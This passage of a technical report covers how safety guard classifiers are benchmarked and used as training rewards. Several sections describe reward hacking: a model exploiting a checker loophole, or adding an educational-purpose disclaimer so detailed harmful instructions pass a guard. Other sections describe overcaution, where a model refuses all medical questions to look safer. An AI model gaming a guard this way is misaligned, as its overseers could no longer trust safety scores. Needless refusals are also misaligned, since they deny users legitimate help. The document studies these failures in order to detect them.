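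## Comparing figures across benchmarks and with real traffic

*CourtGuard* reports F1 scores for WildGuard on eight benchmarks, ranging from 0.53 on ToxicChat to 1.00 on AdvBenchM, a set of 50 successful jailbreaks. Label errors could explain some of this spread, but the scores would differ even if every label were correct under its own dataset's policy, because benchmarks differ in how they define harm, what raters judge and what share of items is harmful. Evaluators also use different rules to sort a dataset's labels into harmful and harmless.

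### Different policies

The original Llama Guard ranked the Aegis test items well, with an AUPRC of 0.930, but its F1 was only 0.62 because its cut-off didn't suit Aegis's labels. To calculate AUPRC, an evaluator sorts the items by the guard's score, highest first, works out the precision of the list down to each harmful item, and averages these values. If the order is harmful, safe, harmful, safe, the two precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, so AUPRC is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate. More than half of the Aegis test set is harmful, so a random ranking would score above 0.5, but 0.930 is still a good result.

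Llama Guard's F1 was 0.62, but flagging every item would have given it about 0.70 or more, so its mistakes must have been mostly misses. If nearly all its flags were correct, it caught only about 45% of the harmful items. Meta trained it under its own policy, which apparently calls fewer things harmful than Aegis's does. A developer with some labels made under the new policy can fix this by lowering the cut-off for flagging.

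Lowering the cut-off won't help much if the guard's policy leaves out a type of harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers dangerous content, hate, sexual content and harassment. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested it on HarmBench, which also includes copyright violations, phishing and psychological manipulation. Its ROC AUC was 0.34, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful item scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only about a third of the time. That figure needs some caution because HarmBench has no harmless items, and the paper's main text doesn't identify the ones used for comparison.

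### Prompts, responses and exchanges

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) compares labels for prompts with labels for whole exchanges. It uses 6,000 prompts from four public sources, which had already labelled each prompt malicious or benign. Seven open models answered every prompt, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent.

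The sources had labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but Gemini judged only 3.7% of the exchanges harmful. The two sets of labels matched for 50.46% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.06. Gemini's judgments can't explain the whole gap, because two people also labelled 1,050 of the exchanges, and their labels matched the prompt labels only 57% and 61% of the time.

Most of the mismatches were safe answers to malicious prompts. The published totals imply that about 97% of the harmful exchanges began with a malicious prompt. A guard that matched every prompt label would therefore have 97% recall but only 7% precision against the exchange labels.

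However, part of the gap comes from different definitions. In two of the four sources, "malicious" means prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions and may not ask for anything harmful. Those two sources supplied 84% of the malicious prompts, so the study probably overstates how much the choice between judging prompts and judging exchanges matters.

Mishra and colleagues then tested guards on 6,998 exchanges, of which 3.56% were harmful:

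| Guard and input | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, prompt only | 0.041 | 0.060 | 0.839 |
| WildGuard, prompt and response | 0.615 | 0.501 | 0.735 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompt only | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.731 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompt and response | 0.252 | 0.174 | 0.446 |

When the guards were given only the prompt, their AUPRC was close to that of a random ranking. The reference labels describe what happened after the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the guards classify prompts badly.

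The labels also depend on which model wrote the responses. For 509 of the prompts, at least one of the seven models responded harmfully, but all seven did so for only 18. An evaluator who uses a different model gets a different set of harmful exchanges from the same prompts.

BeaverTails raises a similar problem because its raters judged each question and answer together. Li and colleagues applied those labels to the questions alone to test their own guard, and they treat the mismatch as a source of noise. If a question has four answers and raters called two of them harmful, a guard that sees only the question has to give all four pairs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about two.

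Some evaluators combine judgments of different things into a single verdict. *CourtGuard* does this with WildGuard's three judgments. It counts an exchange as unsafe if WildGuard labeled the response harmful, or if WildGuard labeled the prompt harmful and the response compliant. It counts all other exchanges as safe.

This rule can produce a false alarm even when all three of WildGuard's labels are correct. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the model explains the penalties for animal cruelty without refusing. WildGuard could correctly label the prompt harmful and the response harmless and not a refusal. If the rule treats the lack of a refusal as compliance, the verdict is "unsafe", which counts as a false alarm if the reference label covers only the response.

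The same comparison includes X-Guard, which the evaluators ran on the prompt alone. X-Guard's average F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.84 for WildGuard, but WildGuard also received the responses.

### Turning a dataset's labels into harmful or harmless

ToxicChat labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, so an evaluator has to decide which labels count as harmful. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a message as harmful if either label is positive. It uses only human-labelled messages, which leaves 2,853 in the test set, of which 362 (12.7%) are harmful.

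Suppose 40 of the 362 are jailbreaks without a toxicity label, and a guard flags all 40. It also catches 260 of the other 322 and raises 150 false alarms:

| What counts as harmful | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or jailbreaking | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Toxic only | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The guard and the labels are the same in both rows, but F1 differs by about seven points.

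A written description of a test set doesn't always make clear which items were counted as harmful. *CourtGuard* describes a sample of 270 ToxicChat items with 180 instances of toxicity and 90 of jailbreaking. If either label made an item harmful, at least 180 items would be harmful. But the accuracy, recall and F1 published for several guards are consistent with each other only if about 90 items were counted as harmful. Either the evaluators used another rule or the description is wrong.

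A dataset's name may not identify which items were used, either. The full Aegis test set has 1,199 examples, but Hsu and colleagues use only the 359 that consist of a prompt alone. They count 233 of these as harmful, including those marked "Needs Caution".

### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is meant to make comparisons fairer by fixing the items and the mapping rules in advance. It uses 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven datasets, and every model either flags each item or doesn't. Hu published the item identifiers and the rules, so anyone can test a new guard on the same items.

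The seven datasets are BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. ToxiChat is a 2021 collection based on Reddit conversations and is easy to confuse with ToxicChat.

Hu kept each dataset's own labels and the type of item they apply to: question-answer pairs in BeaverTails, prompts in WildGuard, and statements about social groups in ToxiGen. ToxiGen's raters scored toxicity from 1 to 5, so Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the 3s. Leaving out the middle scores probably makes this part of the test easier than real moderation. An average over all seven datasets mixes several definitions of harm, so the results for each dataset are more informative.

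To check the mapping, Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items (25 from each dataset except ToxiGen) without seeing the existing labels. The two models' kappas with the mapped labels were 0.89 and 0.87, and their kappa with each other was 0.92.

Aegis was the exception, because the models agreed with each other (kappa 0.91) more than they agreed with its labels (0.68 and 0.61). The two lower figures are very uncertain, since with 25 items they reflect only about four and five mismatches. If the difference is real, the models may make the same mistakes, or Aegis's raters may have used a different standard from the one Hu gave the models. The audit therefore can't show that the Aegis labels are wrong.

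The benchmark also compares four guards with six general language models. This comparison leaves out the Ethics dataset, which asks whether actions are immoral, because the guards weren't built to judge that. The guards wrongly flagged 4% to 19% of harmless items, while the general models averaged 33%. But Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of that average. Over all seven datasets, it flagged 85% of harmless items, while the other five general models averaged 22%.

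The guards' miss rates varied much more, from 11% for WildGuard to 50% for ShieldGemma, which missed most of the BeaverTails harms. WildGuard and Aegis's guard had some advantage because each guard's training data overlapped with the dataset of the same name.

Hu also measured calibration, which is how closely a guard's confidence matches how often it is right. If a guard is right on 80% of the items it labels with 90% confidence, the gap is 0.10. The average gap was between 0.08 and 0.18 for the four guards and 0.21 for the general models.

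### From a benchmark to real traffic

A guard's precision on a benchmark usually won't carry over to real traffic, even if its recall and false-alarm rate do. With a base rate of π, a recall of *t* and a false-alarm rate of *f*:

Precision = π*t* / [π*t* + (1 − π)*f*]

Consider a guard that catches 90% of harmful messages and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 messages, it would produce these results:

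| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 7% | 6,300 | 4,650 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At a base rate of one in a thousand, about 98% of the flagged messages are harmless. To raise precision to 50%, the guard would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. An evaluator would have to test about 3,300 harmless items and find no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low. Safety-Flag has only about 100 harmless items per dataset, so a single false alarm raises the measured rate by about one percentage point.

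Differences in base rate can also make a guard look inconsistent across benchmarks. Hsu and colleagues report that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 had an F1 of 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.87 on Aegis. Its ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was 0.94 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on Aegis. A guard with a recall of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on both datasets would have the same F1 scores as Granite Guardian, because 13% of the ToxicChat items were harmful compared with 65% of the Aegis prompts. Granite Guardian's actual error rates may have differed between the datasets, but the difference in base rate could account for the whole gap in F1.

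When the base rate is very high, a guard can get a high F1 by flagging everything. The scores in *CourtGuard* imply that about nine in ten of its BeaverTails items were harmful. Flagging everything would then give an F1 of about 0.95, higher than that of any guard in the comparison. The best of them, WildGuard, scored 0.88.

The base rate can even change which guard is best. The F1 scores below are calculated from Hu's average error rates for the four guards:

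| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 at a 50% base rate | F1 at a 7% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.65 | 0.50 |

WildGuard leads when half the items are harmful, but Llama Guard 3 leads at 7%, where false alarms matter more.

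F1 also doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is. Hu suggests comparing models by (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the base rate and λ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. At a base rate of one in a thousand, WildGuard would be better than Llama Guard 3 only if a miss were more than about 350 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio could be reasonable for bomb-making instructions but not for mild insults.

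Developers should include using no guard in this comparison. By Hu's measure, OLMo-2-7B, a general model, is the best of the six when at most 5% of content is harmful and false alarms count the same as missed harmful content. But at 5%, flagging nothing would produce fewer than half as many mistakes as using OLMo.

Calibration changes with the base rate too. Suppose 90% of the messages that a guard scores at 0.9 are harmful on a balanced test set. In traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, that share falls to about 0.9%, if the score distributions for harmful and harmless messages each stay the same.

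These calculations assume that the guard's error rates are the same on the benchmark and in real traffic, but the false-alarm rate often differs. Many benchmarks include harmless prompts written to look dangerous, while most real messages are ordinary. Suppose a guard flags 20% of harmless messages that look dangerous and 0.5% of other harmless messages. Its false-alarm rate would be about 10% on a benchmark where half the harmless messages look dangerous, but about 0.9% in traffic where 2% do.

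A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by auditing a random sample of real traffic the same way as a test set. The share of flagged messages that reviewers call harmful then estimates precision without a separate estimate of the base rate.

### Why recall changes with the mix of harms

A guard's overall recall can differ between a benchmark and real traffic, even though the formula for recall doesn't include the base rate. This is because overall recall is an average of the guard's recall on each type of harm, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a guard catches 95% of sexual content and 60% of requests for help with crime. Its recall is 78% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both, but 64% on a service where 90% of the harmful messages are about crime.

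A guard's performance can vary widely between types of harm. Hsu and colleagues built a test of 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half of them harmful. Granite Guardian's F1 was 0.69 overall, 1.00 for political manipulation and 0.18 for scams. Many of the scams imitated local shopping sites or used Taiwanese financial slang. A payment company in Taiwan would learn little from the overall score about how well the guard detects scams.

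Li and colleagues found a smaller spread with their own guard, which compares a prompt with groups of known safe and unsafe examples. Its ROC AUC on BeaverTails questions was 0.96 for sexual content and 0.80 for illegal acts. They attribute the difference to how similar the items within each category are. Sexual content tends to use distinctive words, while their "illegal acts" category combines five quite different subjects.

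If a report gives recall for each type of harm, a developer can recalculate the average using the mix in their own traffic. The result is approximate, because a category such as fraud may cover different requests on different services. Users may also learn which requests get past the guard and send more of them, which would lower recall over time.

### What a report should state

To make precision and recall comparable, a report should state:

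- **The items:** the dataset's exact name, version and split, any items left out, and preferably a list of item identifiers.
- **The judged unit:** whether raters judged the prompt, the response or the exchange, what the guard saw, and which model wrote the responses.
- **The policies:** the label policy the raters followed and the policy given to the guard.
- **The mapping rule:** which of the dataset's labels count as harmful, and how the evaluator treated borderline items.
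- **The guard's settings:** its version, prompt, mode and cut-off, how its output became a single verdict, and which data the evaluator used to choose the cut-off.
- **The four counts:** hits, false alarms, misses and correct passes for each dataset, so that readers can recalculate precision at another base rate.
- **The breakdown:** recall for each type of harm, and separate false-alarm rates for ordinary messages and harmless messages that look dangerous.
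- **Training overlap:** whether the guard trained on the same dataset or on labels from the same raters.
- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals for precision and recall.
- **The expected traffic:** for any claim about real use, the assumed base rate and mix of harms, and where those estimates came from.

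## Judging what a reward built on these labels encodes

The simplest way to turn a guard's output into a reward is to give a response 1 if the guard passes it and 0 if the guard flags it. Another is to use 1 − *s*, where *s* is the guard's harm score. Both rewards favour responses that raters would probably have called harmless, which aren't always the responses that do the least harm.

### What a guard's score predicts

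Developers usually train a guard by minimising its log loss, which is −log *s* for a response labelled harmful and −log(1 − *s*) for one labelled harmless, where *s* is the guard's score. If a share *v* of raters would call a response harmful, the average loss is −*v* log *s* − (1 − *v*) log(1 − *s*), which is lowest when *s* = *v*. With enough individual labels, the score should therefore approach the vote share among raters who follow that policy.

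A vote share measures how many raters call a response harmful, not how much harm it could do. Four of ten raters called the paracetamol response harmful, so its score should be about 0.4. If the policy covers insults, all ten might call a crude insult harmful, as they would instructions for making a nerve agent. Both would score close to 1, and a reward of 1 − *s* would penalise them about equally.

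Training on majority labels makes the scores more extreme. If 60% of raters would call a response harmful, the majority vote of three raters will label it harmful 65% of the time. If 80% of raters would, that rises to 90% of the time.

In practice, a score of 0.6 could have at least three explanations:

- Raters are split. New raters would disagree about the response too.
- The input is unfamiliar. Raters might all agree about a scam written in local slang, but the guard has seen few examples like it.
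- The guard is poorly calibrated. Raters may call 90% of the responses that score 0.6 harmful, or only 30%.

Calibration is the easiest of these to fix. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), by one number chosen using labelled data. This cut the calibration error of six general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order of their confidence scores.

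Rescaling a guard's harm scores can change which model gets the better average reward. Suppose model X's two responses have harm scores of 0.02 and 0.60, and model Y's both score 0.30. Y has the lower average, 0.30 compared with 0.31. Dividing the log-odds by 3 changes the averages to 0.37 for X and 0.43 for Y, so X now looks safer. A developer who plans to average scores should calibrate the guard first.

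### When label errors change the order of two models

Suppose a guard reproduces its labels exactly, mistakes included. It then flags a harmful output with probability *a* and a safe one with probability *b*, the label error rates used earlier. If a model's outputs are harmful at a rate *h*, the guard's expected flag rate is:

*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*h*

For two models with harm rates *h*₁ and *h*₂, the flag rates differ by (*a* − *b*)(*h*₁ − *h*₂). If *a* and *b* are the same for both models and *a* is greater than *b*, the more harmful model has the higher expected flag rate. The flag rates are a less reliable guide to how much more harmful it is. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.02, harm rates of 4% and 2% give flag rates of 5.5% and 3.8%, so halving the harm rate reduces the flag rate by only about a third.

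The order can reverse if the error rates depend on the topic. Suppose *a* stays at 0.9 and one model produces 4% harmful outputs on topics where *b* is 0.01. Its flag rate is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.04 = 4.6%. Another model produces 2% harmful outputs on medical topics, where *b* is 0.10. Its flag rate is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 11.6%, about two and a half times as high, even though it produces harmful outputs half as often. The order reverses when *b* on medical topics exceeds about 0.028.

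Giving both models the same prompts removes differences in topic, but the models can still answer the same prompt differently. Suppose 20% of prompts are medical, 2% of a model's answers are harmful on every topic, and *b* is 0.10 for medical answers and 0.01 for everything else, including refusals. The flag rate is 4.5%. If the model learns to refuse every medical question, the flag rate falls to 2.4%. About five-sixths of that drop comes from fewer false alarms, and the rest comes from fewer harmful answers.

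### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage, because training reinforces whatever triggers them.

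Many of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If *a* and *b* are constant, subtracting the average reward removes *b* and leaves a signal proportional to *a* − *b*, before dividing by the standard deviation. So a false-alarm rate that is equally high for every answer to a medical question does less damage than one that is high for detailed answers and low for refusals.

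Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random reward errors by training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. With correct rewards, its best average score on the validation problems was 0.900. Reversing the test results 10% of the time gave 0.891 when done for whole groups of responses and 0.864 when done for individual responses. When a small language model judged the code instead, the score reached only 0.704, though this is from a single training run.

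This tolerance may not carry over to harm, which is much rarer than faulty code. If 1% of outputs are harmful and a guard misclassifies 10% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, 92% of its flags are false alarms.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic answers also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". After training with this checker, the model answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

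A guard could have the same kind of loophole. In the study of RAG-Safety-Bench described earlier, automated judges passed some detailed instructions accompanied by a statement about educational purposes. If a guard does this reliably, a model could learn to add the statement and keep the instructions. The guard's miss rate before training would underestimate the problem, because few responses would contain the statement yet.

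Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which a checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A guard's error rates, measured on one model's outputs, can therefore be out of date by the end of training, even if the guard hasn't changed.

### Coarse and fine distinctions

Ranking two unsafe responses, or two safe ones, is a finer and harder task than separating safe responses from unsafe ones. BeaverTails has data on both tasks, because its crowdworkers first labelled question-answer pairs and then ranked several answers to each question by harmlessness. Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement on the safe or unsafe labels, but only 60.91% on the harmlessness rankings and 62.39% on the helpfulness rankings.

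If the 60.91% agreement rate is for comparisons of two answers with no ties, workers would agree on half of them by guessing. Kappa would then be about 0.22, compared with an estimated 0.63 for the safe or unsafe labels. If each item also has a right answer and workers make mistakes independently, each worker would get about 73% of the comparisons right and about 90% of the labels.

Agreement on fine distinctions may have been even lower. Workers saw the first-stage labels and had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so the rules settled those comparisons. If these made up a tenth of all comparisons and workers always agreed on them, they agreed on only 57% of the rest. These estimates are uncertain because the 60.91% could instead describe agreement on complete rankings of several answers, which are harder to match.

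Severity levels show a similar pattern. The guard trained on PKU-SafeRLHF separates safe from unsafe pairs well but is much less accurate about how severe the harm is:

| What the guard had to identify | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Minor harm | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate harm | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe harm | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Part of the drop comes from rarity, since minor and severe harm each make up only about 6% of all pairs. But minor harm has a much lower F1 than severe harm at almost the same frequency, so minor harm is probably also harder to identify.

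Some evidence does support finer scores. Ji and colleagues also trained a cost model, which gives each response a harmfulness score instead of a verdict. Its average score followed human safety grades closely, and a score of zero matched the boundary between the grades people considered safe and unsafe. However, averages can follow grades closely even if the model often ranks two individual responses in the wrong order, and training methods like GRPO depend on comparing individual responses.

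A developer should be cautious about rewarding small differences in score. A change that lowers a response's harm score from 0.9 to 0.1 probably changes how most raters would label it, but one that lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.02 may only make the response look more like the safe examples in the training data. One solution is to give full reward to every response below a chosen score.

### What a reward fitted to mixed raters averages

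Many developers fit a reward to comparisons instead of labels. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response a value *u* and assumes that raters choose A over B with probability *e*^*u*(A) / (*e*^*u*(A) + *e*^*u*(B)). Training finds the values that best predict the raters' choices, without information about who made each choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters want different things, this method ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response in the set.

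The result can depend on which other responses are in the set. Suppose there are three responses to the paracetamol question:

- A gives the dangerous dose and advises medical help.
- B gives only the number of a poisons helpline.
- C refuses to answer.

Six of ten raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other four prefer B to C and C to A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so it averages 70%. The fitted reward ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer leaves C out of the data, A ranks first.

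Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel. Suppose the six raters grade A's harm as 0 and B's as 1, while the other four grade A's as 4 and B's as 0. A's average harm is 1.6 and B's is 0.6. A reward fitted to the grades by least squares would approach these averages and favour B. A reward fitted only to comparisons of A and B would favour A, because more raters prefer it.

The two methods rank responses in the same order if disagreement affects every response in the same way, for example by adding random variation with the same spread to each value. That is unlikely for harm, because raters disagree much more about dual-use answers than about cake recipes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average value.

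They tested the practical effect on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The jailbreak rate below is the share of jailbreak prompts for which a harmful response gets a higher reward than a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the response that raters judged more helpful gets the higher reward.

| Training data and method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
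|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional method, average value | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional method, pessimistic value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional method predicts a range of values for each response instead of one number. The pessimistic version scores the response by the bottom 1% of that range. A response that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other gets a low score, which explains the lower jailbreak rate.

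The pessimistic version would probably give the paracetamol response a low reward. Four of ten raters objected to it, and the bottom 1% of the range would reflect only their view. A developer might want that for bomb-making instructions, but it lets a small minority of raters veto ordinary safety information. The helpfulness test wouldn't necessarily detect this problem, because it doesn't measure borderline questions separately.

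### Tail objectives

Training usually maximises the average reward, so many very safe responses can make up for a few terrible ones. A tail objective concentrates on the worst responses. The most common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which has two parts:

- The value at risk, VaR, is the reward below which a chosen fraction α of outcomes fall.
- CVaR is the average reward of the outcomes at or below that value.

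Suppose that of ten responses, one has a reward of 0.1, one has 0.5 and eight have 0.95. The average is 0.82. With α = 0.2, VaR is 0.5 and CVaR, the average of the worst two, is 0.30.

CVaR is a sensible choice if the reward measures harm accurately. But when labels are noisy and harm is rare, most of the tail can be false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a guard with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.02 flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 288 flagged outputs, or 31%, are harmful.

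The problem grows as the model improves:

| True harm rate | Flag rate | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |

The same false alarms affect ordinary training on the average reward, but a tail objective gives them more weight. If α is 2.9%, each output in the tail counts about 35 times as much as it would in an average over all outputs.

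Some topics can also make up a much larger share of the tail than of all outputs. Suppose a tenth of the outputs are medical, with *b* = 0.10 for those and about 0.011 for the rest, which keeps the overall rate at 0.02. Medical outputs then account for 108 of the 288 flags, or 38%, and only nine of those 108 are harmful.

CVaR works particularly badly with a yes-or-no reward. If α is smaller than the flag rate, the whole tail consists of flagged outputs with a reward of 0, so CVaR is 0 for every such model and can't rank them. If α is larger, CVaR equals 1 − (flag rate)/α, which ranks models in the same order as the average reward.

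Continuous scores avoid this. They could also make the tail cleaner than 31% if harmful outputs score higher than false alarms, but the extreme tail will be worse if the guard gives its highest scores to false alarms.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to continue toxic text without being toxic. Training began with all the outputs in each batch and gradually narrowed to those with the lowest rewards. On the worst prompts from one dataset of online comments, the average score, where higher means less toxic, was 2.06, compared with 1.69 for ordinary training.

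But the same classifier, toxic-bert, supplied the training scores and measured the improvement. In one published example, the model after ordinary training continued a complaint about an article by calling it "rubbish" and received a low score of −2.49. The continuation is rude, but many raters working under a guard's harm policy would pass it.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that lets the user choose α when generating text. On a safety task, they used a cost model from the BeaverTails group for both training and the main evaluation. For the worst 20% of responses, the average score rose from −2.83 before training to 8.54 after.

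Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4, to compare the responses. It never chose the untrained model's responses over the new model's on this task, so the large improvement didn't appear only in the cost model's scores. Adding a second scorer strengthens the evidence, but Gemma may make some of the same mistakes as the cost model. Liu and colleagues call their scores imperfect proxies for human judgment and leave human evaluation to future work.

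### Checks before using a guard as a reward

Four checks would catch many of these problems. The estimates below use 57 seconds per judgment, the median in the WildGuardMix relabelling, and pay of $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, which Ji and colleagues report for the PKU-SafeRLHF workers.

| Check | Amount of work | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rates by topic | 10 topics, 200 outputs each, two reviewers | 63 | $510–570 |
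| Review of the worst-scored outputs | 200 outputs at each of 10 stages of training, two reviewers | 63 | $510–570 |
| Finding split items | 2,000 outputs, five raters | 158 | $1,270–1,440 |
| Separate panel for evaluation | 4,700 outputs from each of two models, two reviewers | 298 | $2,390–2,700 |

These are low estimates, partly because they leave out recruitment and training. A medical specialist at $100 an hour would cost over ten times as much.

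To estimate the guard's error rates by topic, reviewers judge a random sample of outputs on each topic without seeing the guard's verdicts. With 200 mostly safe outputs, a false-alarm rate of 10% produces about 20 false alarms and a rate of 1% about two, which is enough to tell the rates apart. The developer should also compare the guard's error rates on detailed answers and refusals within the same topic, since a model can switch between them during training.

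Miss rates take much more work to measure. If 1% of outputs are harmful, finding 50 harmful ones means reviewing about 5,000 outputs, or 158 hours of work for two reviewers on a single topic. Collecting known harmful responses takes less work, but the guard may miss a different share of those than of the harmful responses the model produces in training.

Human review of the worst-scored outputs measures what fraction of them are really harmful. If 31% of a sample of 200 are harmful, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Repeating the review during training matters because both the outputs and the guard's error rates will change. Reviewers should also read some highly rewarded outputs, since any harmful responses the model has learned to get past the guard won't be among the worst-scored.

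A second language model can do some of this work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an appeals method for mathematics, in which a language model rechecks answers that a simple program rejected. The method uses the results to estimate how often the program rejects correct answers, and corrects the training accordingly. For a guard, the second model would recheck flagged outputs. This adds few model calls when flags are rare, but any harmful output the second model wrongly clears earns a full reward. Using many judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

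If the policy doesn't settle whether a response is harmful, the safety reward shouldn't push the model in either direction. A reward of 0.5 usually does push it, even though 0.5 is midway between 0 and 1. Suppose a GRPO group has eight responses, seven with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5 because raters split on it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the split response an advantage of −2.65. A reward of 0 would give the same advantage, so the model gets the full penalty for a response that raters couldn't agree on.

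Leaving the split item out of the comparison avoids the penalty, but to find such items the developer needs several independent votes or a guard that predicts vote shares well. Leaving them out also weakens control. With no safety signal on borderline responses, the helpfulness reward determines what the model does, and the model may learn to make harmful answers look borderline. Reviewers should therefore check whether the share of split items rises during training.

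A separate panel of people who didn't label the guard's training data should judge the model's outputs from before and after training, in random order and under the written policy. If the guard's score improves but the panel finds no less harm, the model has probably just learned to score well on the guard. The panel should also record needless refusals, because a model that refuses every medical question can score as safer on the guard.

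This check needs the most outputs because harm is rare. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 4,700 outputs from each model. With difficult prompts that raise the rates to 20% and 10%, it takes about 200 from each, but the result would apply only to prompts of that kind.

For tail objectives, Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. Human judgment then determines which responses are in the tail, so the guard's false alarms no longer fill it. This takes much more work, because reviewers have to score at least ten responses to a prompt to find its worst tenth.
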